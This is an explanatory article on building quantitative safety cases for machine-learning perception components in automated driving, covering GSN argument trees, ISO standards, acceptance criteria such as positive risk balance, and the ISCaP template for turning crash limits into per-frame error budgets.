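# Quantitative safety cases for machine-learning components in automated driving

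## What is a safety case for a machine-learning component in automated driving?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and regulations require one in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. In automated driving, the argument has to cover software trained on examples rather than written by hand, especially the perception software that finds pedestrians, vehicles and signs in sensor data. In a quantitative safety case, engineers state how often this software makes errors, how often those errors lead to harm, and whether the result stays under a permitted rate.

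An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a human supervising. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends it to drive. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In the paper's simplified example of such a system, the ODD includes darkness and tunnels and excludes rain and construction sites. When the jam clears, the system prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, it stops in its lane. A safety case applies only within its stated ODD, because a detector that is safe enough for a motorway jam may be inadequate on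 a street near a school.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through a road-sign example in which information passes along a chain of components in the vehicle. A camera delivers images, and a pre-processing step evens out the light and removes noise. An object detector then draws a box around each object and labels it. A database tracks the objects and estimates where they are heading, a decision component plans the manoeuvre, and control electronics work the brakes, accelerator and steering. The detector is typically a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings adjusted during training. If it misses a stop sign, the vehicle may enter a junction at speed. If it reads an exit-lane sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, the vehicle may stop on the main carriageway.

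### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British practitioners' body, publishes its reference document, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal (a rectangle) holds a claim. A strategy (a parallelogram) describes how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution (a circle) refers to an item of evidence. A context (a rounded box) defines the scope of a claim. An assumption (an oval marked A) is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification (an oval marked J) gives the reason for a choice. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads attach the contexts, assumptions and justifications.

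A small tree for a pedestrian detector might look like this:

```
G1  Goal: The pedestrian detector is safe enough for the traffic-jam system.
    C1  Context: Motorway jams, up to 60 km/h, no rain.
    S1  Strategy: Argue over each kind of detector error that can
        cause hazardous behaviour.
        A1  Assumption: Missed pedestrians and false detections are
            the only such errors.
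        J1  Justification: The two kinds of error need different tests.
        G2  Goal: Missed pedestrians cause late braking less often
            than the limit allows.
            Sn1  Solution: Test results on labelled recordings of pedestrians.
        G3  Goal: False detections cause needless hard braking less often
            than the limit allows.
            Sn2  Solution: Log of false alarms from test drives.
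```

Whoever signs this tree asserts that if G2 and G3 are true, G1 is true. G2 and G3 are leaf claims, because evidence supports them directly. The layout also makes the argument easier to attack. For example, a detector can find a pedestrian but place them several metres too far away. This error is neither a miss nor a false alarm, so A1 is wrong, and G1 can be false even when G2 and G3 are true. A specific doubt like this is called a defeater. G2 has a different weakness. It is a claim about braking, but the tests on recordings measure how many pedestrians the detector misses, and nothing in the tree connects the two.

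SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Authors can mark an unfinished goal with a hollow diamond beneath it. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) does this when breaking down the claim that a network "is sufficiently safe". It develops the branch on reliability and leaves open the branch on interpretability, robustness and other properties. The main alternative notation, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, has different symbols but much the same logic. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for its templates.

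### From a late brake to an injury

Suppose a vehicle driven by an ADS comes round a bend towards a car stopped in its lane, and brakes late. The late braking is the hazardous behaviour. It causes the hazard, or potential source of harm, which is that the vehicle closes on the stopped car without enough room to stop. Harm is an injury to someone in either car. Late braking does not always end in a collision, and many collisions injure nobody, so the three need separate numbers.

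Werling and colleagues multiply the rates and probabilities along this chain. In an example with invented figures, the ADS meets a stopped car once in ten hours of driving and brakes late in one of every 100,000 encounters. The hazard rate, the expected frequency of late braking, is then one per million hours. If half of the late brakings end in a collision and a tenth of those collisions injure someone, the injury rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one injury in 20 million hours. This rate is the scenario's contribution to the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. Lowering the top speed might reduce the residual risk without changing how often the ADS brakes late, because fewer late brakings would end in a collision and the collisions would be less severe.

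The unit in which failures are measured matters as much as the number. Zhao and colleagues distinguish systems that operate continuously, for which engineers count failures per unit of time, from systems that respond to discrete demands, for which they count failures per demand. Keeping a safe distance behind a lorry is a continuous task, while braking for a stopped car is a response to a demand. For a neural network that processes camera images, the measure is errors per image, which can be converted into a hazard rate only after someone has worked out how errors in successive images affect the vehicle.

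Not every misperception, an output that differs from the true state of the scene, matters for safety. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) note in *The missing link* that missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while missing a distant one may be harmless. One hazardous behaviour can also have many causes. Werling and colleagues name a software bug, a flipped bit in the hardware and a classification error as possible causes of the same false braking. Their hazard analysis therefore covers only the vehicle's behaviour and leaves the causes for later.

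### Why a learned component needs a different argument

The safety argument for ordinary software starts from a specification. Engineers trace each requirement to the code, test it, and fix every error they find. They seldom claim a failure rate because, according to Werling and colleagues, there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. Standards instead prescribe development methods that become more demanding as the risk rises, so a safety case for ordinary software is largely about how it was built.

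A learned detector has no complete specification, because nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, and a single high-definition frame contains more than six million values. Developers use a data set instead, which Zhao and colleagues call at best an incomplete description of the problem. Requirements on the output are easier to write. For example, Salay and colleagues quote a requirement from earlier work that the detector shall place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. This requirement specifies how accurate the detector must be, but not which images contain a pedestrian.

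Some errors also remain no matter how long developers work. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the ADS detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. No current perception system can meet this requirement with "probability 1", and intensive testing will always turn up violations. If engineers had to resolve every known error, they would never finish. Developers must instead claim that errors of a stated kind occur less often than a stated rate, which is why safety cases for learned components become quantitative even where those for ordinary software do not.

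That rate is hard to extrapolate from tests. A network that handles one image correctly may fail on another that looks almost the same to a person, so engineers cannot use one test to represent a whole class of inputs, as they often do with hand-written code. The measured rate also depends on the mix of test images. Zhao and colleagues define a network's generalisation error as its chance of a wrong output, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. Suppose a detector errs on one image in 1,000 in dry weather and on one in 50 in rain. Tests on dry days alone would give an error rate of 0.1%, but the rate would be 0.48% on a road where it rains a fifth of the time.

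It would take a substantial fleet and many years of road testing to show that even a reasonably safe system is safe. Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap." Testing the whole vehicle this way would avoid a separate argument about the network, but because it requires so much testing, there is interest in splitting the safety claim into parts that smaller tests can support.

### What the three ISO standards cover

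The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction because of hardware faults or mistakes in design and code. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injury, the exposure to the situation and how easily people can control the outcome. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers applying the standard assume that the specified function is safe and look for deviations from it. In an example from Werling and colleagues, if nobody has written a requirement to slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction.

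ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses harm caused by the limits of the design or by foreseeable misuse, without any fault in the system, as when a sensor cannot detect an obstacle in a certain light. Most errors of a learned detector belong in this category, and a low rating under ISO 26262 does not rule them out. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver-assistance feature that allows hands-off driving on motorways. In this example, the perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the feature becomes available to the driver. The functional-safety analysis rates this error QM because the driver remains responsible, even though it could cause a collision with severe injuries.

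ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the three standards, and ISO already lists it for revision. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by AI elements, chiefly machine learning, and extends the two older standards without replacing them. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, link them to requirements on the data, then verify the trained model and monitor it in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a conventional pre-processing step stays under ISO 26262 even inside the AI system.

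According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already used the two older standards to break the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 calls for that breakdown in systems without a supervising driver, but they find it vague on the method. A developer can therefore follow all three documents and still have no reason for setting the detector's permitted error rate at one figure rather than ten times that figure.

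### The first safety cases for learned components

Safety cases for neural networks predate recent work on automated driving; Salay and colleagues trace them to work by Kurd and others. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) addressed safety cases for machine learning in vehicles. Both efforts used GSN, and Salay and colleagues considered both high-level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) examined how machine learning affects that standard's safety lifecycle and recommended changes to accommodate it.

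A later paper by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues was a collaboration between engineers at Bosch and researchers at York. Two of the York researchers, Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli, then worked on a full method, published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It combines a development process with reusable argument patterns, which are GSN trees with blanks to fill in. In the process's six stages, developers define the scope of the component's safety role, translate the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model, and then assure the data, the training, the verification and the deployment in turn. Each stage supplies evidence for its part of the tree, and if verification gives a bad result, the team may have to go back and collect more data.

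AMLAS provides a repeatable structure for the component's safety case, but it also takes the system-level safety requirements as an input. Turning them into requirements on the model remains difficult. In a more recent York paper, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues rank systematically specifying traceable safety requirements for machine learning among the most significant challenges in the field.

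### Allocating a target and propagating results

Engineers can use an argument tree with numbers in it in two directions. Working top-down, they start from a permitted rate of harm and allocate a target to each component. They can also work bottom-up, propagating measured error rates through the tree to calculate how much harm follows. In the stopped-car example, suppose the whole vehicle's target allows at most 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour from this scenario. Top-down, the ADS may then brake late in at most one encounter out of 500,000. Bottom-up, the measured rate of one in 100,000 gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, five times the limit.

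Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, gives a top-down example with stop signs. Vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Combined with the number of signs the vehicle is expected to pass in that distance, this gives a permitted chance of missing any one sign. The system architect then considers how many frames of detection the decision component needs, how fast the vehicle may be travelling and how well it brakes on a bad road. The result is a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of frames once it is within 80 metres. Hawkins describes this derivation without the arithmetic, which matters because the chance of missing a sign completely depends on how errors are distributed across frames. A detector that meets the 95% requirement will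 almost never miss a sign completely if its errors fall at random across frames, but it could miss one sign in twenty completely if they cluster on faded or half-hidden signs.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe how to work back from the requirements to the risk. Developers measure each requirement's metric across many test scenarios, estimate the residual risk and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the estimate is too high, they tighten a requirement, for example by raising the confidence the software must have before it acts from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again. Werling and colleagues also work in both directions, deriving requirements from the vehicle's risk limit and then simulating the finished design with measured uncertainties to check whether it stays within that limit.

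Neither direction works if the middle of the tree is missing, which is what Salay and colleagues found in an earlier template for autonomous systems by Bloomfield and others. One of its sample vehicle-level claims is that crashes average at most 89 per million miles, with 95% confidence. A component-level one is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no steps to show how many of the detector's errors on the other 13% lead to a crash, so Salay and colleagues designed their own template, ISCaP, to supply those steps.

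## How is the acceptable rate of harm set?

The permitted error rate of a detector follows from the acceptance criterion at the top of the argument tree, which is the highest rate of a stated harm that the developer and the regulator will accept. Accident statistics give the rate at which human drivers injure people, but someone still has to decide whether an ADS may match that rate or must stay well below it, and which people and crashes count.

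### The rationales in ISO 21448

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer derives a numerical acceptance criterion from ISO 21448. The standard lists four rationales for such a criterion and permits others. Each rationale requires a benchmark, which is an event or quantity that the developer compares with the new risk.

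Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the developer keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the risk reduction is worth. The acceptable rate of harm is the rate that remains after this process. Suppose an extra sensor costs €1,000 per vehicle and would cut the injury rate by 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour over 5,000 hours of automated driving. It would prevent 10⁻⁵ injuries per vehicle at a cost of €100 million per injury prevented, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. If the sensor cost €10, preventing an injury would cost €1 million, and leaving the sensor out would be much harder to defend.

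Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) limits the deaths a new technology may add to a small fraction of the natural death rate in the age group least likely to die. If that rate is 2 in 10,000 a year and the permitted addition is 5%, the technology may cause one death per 100,000 people a year. The hourly limit is then 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths for someone who spends 500 hours a year in the vehicle and ten times as much for someone who spends 50, so the developer also has to choose whose use to base the limit on.

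The third rationale, *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME, "globally at least equivalent"), requires the new system to be no more dangerous overall than what it replaces. The acceptable rate of harm can come from accident statistics in the target market or from the acceptance criterion of a comparable, established system. A manufacturer with an approved motorway system could apply the same limit to its next model, but any leniency in that limit would remain.

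A positive risk balance (PRB) requires the ADS to cause less harm on average than human drivers in the same conditions. Both worked examples below use it as their rationale.

The only other rationale Betschinske and colleagues know of is "Effectively No Fleet Incidents", which Stellet and colleagues proposed. Its limit depends on the size of the fleet, unlike the limit under a positive risk balance. If 100,000 vehicles each drive themselves for 5,000 hours, the rate must be below 2 × 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour to keep the expected number of incidents below one. Doubling the fleet halves the permitted rate.

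### The standard's automatic-braking example

An annex to ISO 21448 derives a criterion for automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. The hazardous behaviour is braking for nothing, because the vehicle behind may run into the braking car, or its occupants may fall. In the example, unintended braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by human drivers. Betschinske and colleagues give the benchmark as

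```
B = M / A

M = distance driven by all vehicles in a year
A = number of rear-end collisions in that year
B = average distance between rear-end collisions
```

The following figures are invented. If vehicles in a country drive 600 billion km a year (M) and have 200,000 rear-end collisions (A), B is 3 million km. Both statistics are uncertain, so the standard's example uses the upper bound for M and the lower bound for A, which gives the largest B and therefore the strictest limit. With bounds of 630 billion km and 180,000 collisions, B rises to 3.5 million km.

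Developers can then adjust the benchmark. A safety factor above 1 makes the limit stricter than the human record, and a factor of 2 gives one unintended braking in 7 million km. A correction factor below 1 discounts collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake, because these are a poor comparison for unintended braking. Developers can estimate their share by simulation. If they make up half the collisions, removing them from A doubles the distance to 14 million km. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. If it can prevent 70% of them, the limit becomes one unintended braking in 20 million km.

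Together the three factors tighten the limit almost sixfold. The safety factor is a choice, and the other two are estimates of what would have happened in crashes that nobody observed closely, so none of the three comes directly from the accident record.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets a behaviour, unintended braking, against a harm. Many unintended brakings hurt nobody. If one in ten ended in a collision, a system that just met the limit would cause one collision in 200 million km. Betschinske and colleagues accept this conservatism but point out that it takes more effort to show that the system meets the limit. Although the standard does not name a rationale for the example, they read it as a positive risk balance, in which a system built to prevent rear-end collisions must not cause more of them than it could prevent.

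### BMW's target

For an ADS, the comparison has to cover everything the human driver used to do. Werling and colleagues count injuries per hour of driving and group them with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). In their illustration, with invented figures, human drivers in motorway jams cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in an estimated 10⁹ hours. Severe and fatal injuries together give

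(140 + 10) / 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or one in about 6.7 million hours. The text calls this class "slight injuries and higher", which is a slip. The paper's own table defines the class, I2+, as severe or higher. Slight injuries belong to I1+, where the rate is six times as high.

The system must do better than human drivers in every class, and by a margin. Werling and colleagues multiply the system's rate by a factor k greater than 1 and require the result to stay below the human rate. With k = 2, chosen here only to show the effect, the limits are:

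| Injury class | Scale value | Human injuries in 10⁹ hours | Human rate per hour | Limit for the ADS per hour (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1+ (slight or worse) | 1 or more | 900 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| I2+ (severe or worse) | 3 or more | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| I3 (fatal) | 5 or more | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Each injury class includes the worse ones because the chance of a slight or worse injury keeps rising with impact speed, while the chance of only a slight injury eventually falls as more of the injured are badly hurt or killed. Counting slight injuries separately would also make a system look better if it turned slight injuries into severe ones.

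Ten deaths is a small sample from which to estimate the human fatality rate. If deaths occur at random, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 18 deaths, so the true rate could be half the quoted figure or nearly twice as high. This uncertainty could cancel a safety factor of 2, without counting any uncertainty in the ADS's own rate.

### From harm to hazardous behaviour

The stopped-car example in the previous section turned a limit on injuries into a permitted rate of late braking. For any situation that arises suddenly, Werling and colleagues write the injury rate as

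```
λi = (λs × pb) × pc × pi

λi = injury rate from this scenario, per hour
λs = rate of the scenario, per hour
pb = probability of the hazardous behaviour, given the scenario
pc = probability of a collision, given the behaviour
pi = probability of an injury, given a collision
```

The scenario rate comes from fleet data, the collision probability from simulations or simple formulas, and the injury probability from accident statistics and crash simulations. Once the developer sets a budget for λi, the only unknown is pb.

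In one of the paper's examples, a car has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the ADS's path. The vehicle ahead steers round it. If the ADS carries on in the middle of its lane, it hits the car. Fleet data put the scenario at once in 50 hours, so λs is 2 × 10⁻² per hour. A collision is certain without a reaction (pc = 1), and one collision in ten is fatal (pi = 0.1). A system that never reacted would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. The budget for this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human fatality rate in the illustration above. Solving for the unknown gives

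pb = 10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻² × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The ADS is allowed to fail to react in one encounter out of two million. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is one failure per 100 million hours of driving. Werling and colleagues conclude that the design must rely on redundancy.

Other hazards need no requirement. They estimate that a tree falls between the ADS and the vehicle ahead at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the system never reacts and every such fall causes a collision, a one-in-ten chance of severe injury gives a severe-injury rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is 0.4% of the rate for human drivers, and they accept it without a countermeasure.

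For a continuous task such as following a lorry, where the ADS could brake too little or even accelerate, the formula uses the share of driving time spent in the situation, ps, and the hourly rate of the hazardous behaviour while it lasts, λb:

```
λi = (ps × λb) × pc × pi
```

Suppose the ADS spends a fifth of its driving time behind lorries, half of the braking failures end in a collision, and a tenth of those collisions are fatal. With the same budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, λb may be at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 10⁻⁷ per hour of following. Werling and colleagues argue that such situations always need a requirement because they take up so much driving time.

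Sometimes the acceptable rate of harm is lower than any available sensor can achieve. In one example, a system changes lanes by itself, and the permitted rate of dangerous lane changes looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the team drops the function. The acceptance criterion can therefore determine which functions the product has, as well as how well they must perform. However, removing a function or narrowing the ODD makes the positive risk balance stricter if human drivers have fewer accidents in the conditions that remain.

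Multiplying the averages is safe only when the factors vary independently. Suppose half of the encounters happen at low speed, where the system fails once in a million and 1% of collisions injure someone. In the other half, at high speed, it fails nine times in a million and 19% of collisions injure someone. The average failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the average injury probability is 10%, so if every failure causes a collision, multiplying the averages gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per encounter. Calculating the two halves separately gives about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, about 70% more, because speed makes both failure and injury more likely. Werling and colleagues recommend cautious estimates, smaller sub-scenarios or a more detailed model in such cases.

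### Objections to a positive risk balance

"Safer than a human driver" can mean several things. The joint report on automated vehicles by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales discusses three possible standards: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, and as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident. It also records the view that all three are too low.

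The choice can change the target considerably. In the earlier example of 150 severe and fatal injuries in 10⁹ hours, suppose that drunk, distracted or speeding drivers do 5% of the driving and cause 60 of the injuries. The remaining drivers cause 90 in 950 million hours, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. An ADS that only matched the overall average would be almost 1.6 times as dangerous as these more careful drivers. Passengers who would otherwise have driven carefully would be worse off, but comparing the ADS with the overall average would not show this.

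Blame also complicates the comparison. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the ADS cannot prevent. This is reasonable for judging a braking system, which cannot stop a lorry from hitting the car from behind in a queue, but the same kinds of collision must then be left out of the human benchmark. Their example uses totals from public accident statistics and does not mention leaving any out. If 50 of the 150 injuries were due to someone else's misconduct, the comparable human rate would be 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and an ADS held to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ could cause 50% more injuries than the drivers it replaced.

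Someone also has to decide which collisions the ADS could have prevented. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the approach in UN Regulation 157, which was adopted in 2021 for a limited class of automated systems. The regulation provides two driver models for three types of motorway event. They separate preventable scenarios, in which the ADS has to avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones. Using a model makes this classification repeatable, but a model with slow reactions would class more crashes as unpreventable than one with fast reactions. Legal fault would be a worse guide, because if an ADS brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, the following driver may be blamed even though the ADS started the sequence. Under BMW's wording, that crash should still count because the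 ADS could have prevented it.

A target taken from crash statistics alone also sets no limit on other kinds of harm. The hazards in a risk framework by the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) include hard braking that hurts passengers, door mechanisms, electric shock and assault on board.

The most serious objection, made by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is that a lower average can hide a transfer of risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city severely injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some period, while an ADS driving the same hours severely injures 40 occupants and 35 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 75, so the risk balance is positive, with a safety factor of 1.3. But pedestrians suffer 75% more injuries, and they neither chose the system nor benefit from riding in it. BMW's criterion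 would not detect this, because it separates injuries by severity and not by victim. That may matter little in a motorway jam, where few people are on foot, but it would matter a great deal for a robotaxi.

One remedy is to also require that the ADS injure no more people in each group of road users than human drivers do. The system in the example above would fail this criterion until the developer improved its pedestrian detection. However, pedestrians account for only a fifth of the injuries caused by human drivers in the example, so their limit is a fifth of the overall limit, and showing that the ADS meets it would take roughly five times as much event-free driving. Splitting the figures further, into children and adults or day and night, would make the limits even harder to check. The law commissions' report discusses both equity in the distribution of risk and the need for measurable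 standards, which conflict here.

A group limit can also delay a system that would reduce injuries overall. In the example, rejecting the system means a net increase of 25 severe injuries in the period, all among vehicle occupants. A utilitarian might accept more pedestrian injuries in exchange for fewer injuries overall. The argument against doing so is that pedestrians have no say in the decision, and the developer can usually reduce their injuries, for instance by lowering the speed on streets with many people on foot.

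ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) can serve as a second criterion. Under ALARP, a developer whose system is already safer than human drivers would still have to add an inexpensive measure that prevents further injuries. A positive risk balance alone does not require this.

### The safety level in the UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted what The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, describes two instruments. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The vote was not final for Regulation 185,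 which the United Nations (2026) circulated in a notice dated 30 July 2026 as a draft that will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. If adopted, it would enter into force at the end of January 2027.

An ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Bennett Jones's summary of the rules, and UN News (2026) reports the requirement in similar terms. The January 2026 draft of the global regulation also required the ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A developer therefore could not rely on the human comparison alone. This partly provides the second criterion that critics of a positive risk balance want, but it does not set a separate limit for pedestrians.

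None of these accounts mentions a numerical limit on harm. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the January draft, only qualitative ones, such as that the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this requires a collision probability of zero, so a developer has to turn it into a rate before testing anything. Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts of both instruments relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

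A proposed guidance text leaves the meaning of "competent and careful" largely to the manufacturer. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the phrase a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, taking national differences into account. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly, or combine approaches, and no approach is presumed better than another. If they use accident data on a population of drivers, they should select, process and interpret the data appropriately.

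This flexibility is useful because a motorway system and a city robotaxi face different risks, and a single worldwide figure would suit neither. But a manufacturer that wants a positive risk balance to count as evidence must first remove the effect of bad driving from the human statistics, as in the calculation above with drunk, distracted and speeding drivers. Two manufacturers could do this differently and arrive at different limits for the same road.

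Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised this problem in comments to the US road-safety regulator on the draft. It accepted the comparison with a hypothetical human driver as a general concept but called it "by itself insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". Without such criteria, it argued, manufacturers cannot certify that they comply, and the regulator cannot check them if doubts arise. It also asked for independent assessment of the safety case. In its December 2024 survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for traditional ones. This is some support for a safety factor above 1, but not for any particular value.

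## How is a hazard rate broken down into smaller claims?

An engineer can't calculate a crash rate from a detection rate alone, such as the 87% for traffic lights in the safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021). The other 13% of images may show lights so far away that the vehicle has another ten seconds to detect them, or they may include every image of the red light at the next junction. The engineer also needs to know how often the vehicle approaches a red light, how many images in a row the detector has to miss before the vehicle drives on, and how often something is crossing.

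### The ISCaP template

Salay and colleagues provide a place for each of these quantities in ISCaP, the Integration Safety Case for Perception. This GSN template connects the vehicle's safety case to the test results for one perception component. Nearly every goal in it is a limit on a probability, written γ. In simplified wording:

```
G-C  Goal: Misperceptions cause crashes at a rate of at most γC.
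  S-HMP  Strategy: Split by hazardous misperception pattern (i).
    G-Res  Goal: Crashes outside every pattern stay within γres.
    G-HMPi  Goal: Crashes in pattern i stay within γi.
      S-HMPi-Struct  Strategy: Split into exposure, misperception and crash.
        G-HBSSi   Goal: The scenario occurs at most this often.
        G-MPi-CR  Goal: The misperceptions end in a crash at most this often.
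        G-MPi-N   Goal: No other misperceptions can cause the crash.
        G-MPi-MR  Goal: The misperceptions occur at most this often.
          S-MPi-PO  Strategy: Split by perception condition (j), such as rain.
            G-POi,j     Goal: The condition's share lies within these bounds.
            G-POi,j-MR  Goal: The misperceptions occur at most this often in it.
              S-POi,j-fMP  Strategy: Go from sequences to single frames.
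                C-Linki,j      Context: The linking expression.
                G-fMPi,j,k-MR  Goal: Frame errors of kind k stay within γi,j,k.
```

In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle waits at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. If it turns too soon, it collides with an approaching car. Salay and colleagues call such a situation a hazardous behaviour sensitive scenario (HBSS) because one particular wrong action leads to a crash. The detector can trigger that action by missing the oncoming car in several successive frames, where a frame is one sensor reading together with the detector's output. The misperception pattern (MP) is the set of all error sequences that trigger the action. The scenario and its pattern together are a hazardous misperception pattern (HMP).

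The top goal, G-C, limits the probability that a crash caused by a misperception occurs in a randomly chosen frame. At ten frames per second, or 36,000 per hour, a limit of 10⁻¹² per frame allows 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour. G-C is defined under the assumption, A-Sys, that everything else in the vehicle works as designed.

The strategy S-HMP divides these crashes among the patterns and a remainder:

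```
P(crash) = P(crash outside every pattern) + Σi P(crash in pattern i)
γC ≥ γres + Σi γi
```

The law of total probability permits this step. If cases do not overlap and together cover everything, their probabilities add up to the total. Where two patterns overlap, analysts treat the overlap as a separate pattern. Otherwise the sum would count some crashes twice and overstate the hazard rate, which is safe but uses up part of the limit unnecessarily.

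Next, S-HMPi-Struct splits each pattern into three factors. The vertical bar means "given":

```
P(crash in pattern i) = P(HBSSi) × P(MPi | HBSSi) × P(crash | HBSSi, MPi)
γi ≥ γi,HBSS × γi,MR × γi,CR
```

This is the chain rule, by which the probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. It holds even if the events are dependent, provided each probability is measured under the conditions to the right of its bar. The product resembles BMW's formula in the previous section, but with the detector's errors in place of the vehicle's late braking. If the left-turn scenario occurs once an hour, the dangerous misperceptions occur in one of every million such turns, and half of them end in a crash, the crash rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

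The exposure figure comes from the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. To estimate the crash factor, engineers can simulate the scenario many times, inject the misperceptions and count the collisions. They can instead set the factor to 1, which cannot underestimate it but makes the final figure higher.

The misperception rate depends heavily on what the detector has to cope with. S-MPi-PO therefore averages it over "perception-only" conditions such as rain, glare or crowding, which affect the detector without restricting how the vehicle drives:

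```
P(MPi | HBSSi) = Σj P(MPi | HBSSi, POi,j) × P(POi,j | HBSSi)
```

The law of total probability applies again within one scenario. Everything outside the named conditions counts as the nominal case, whose share is at most one minus the sum of the lower bounds on the named conditions' shares. Each named condition therefore needs both a lower and an upper bound on its share. Weather records or vehicle sales can supply the shares, but the shares must be specific to the scenario. Rain is more common when the road is slippery, so average rainfall would understate the share of rain in a scenario that involves poor grip.

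### From a sequence of errors to a single frame

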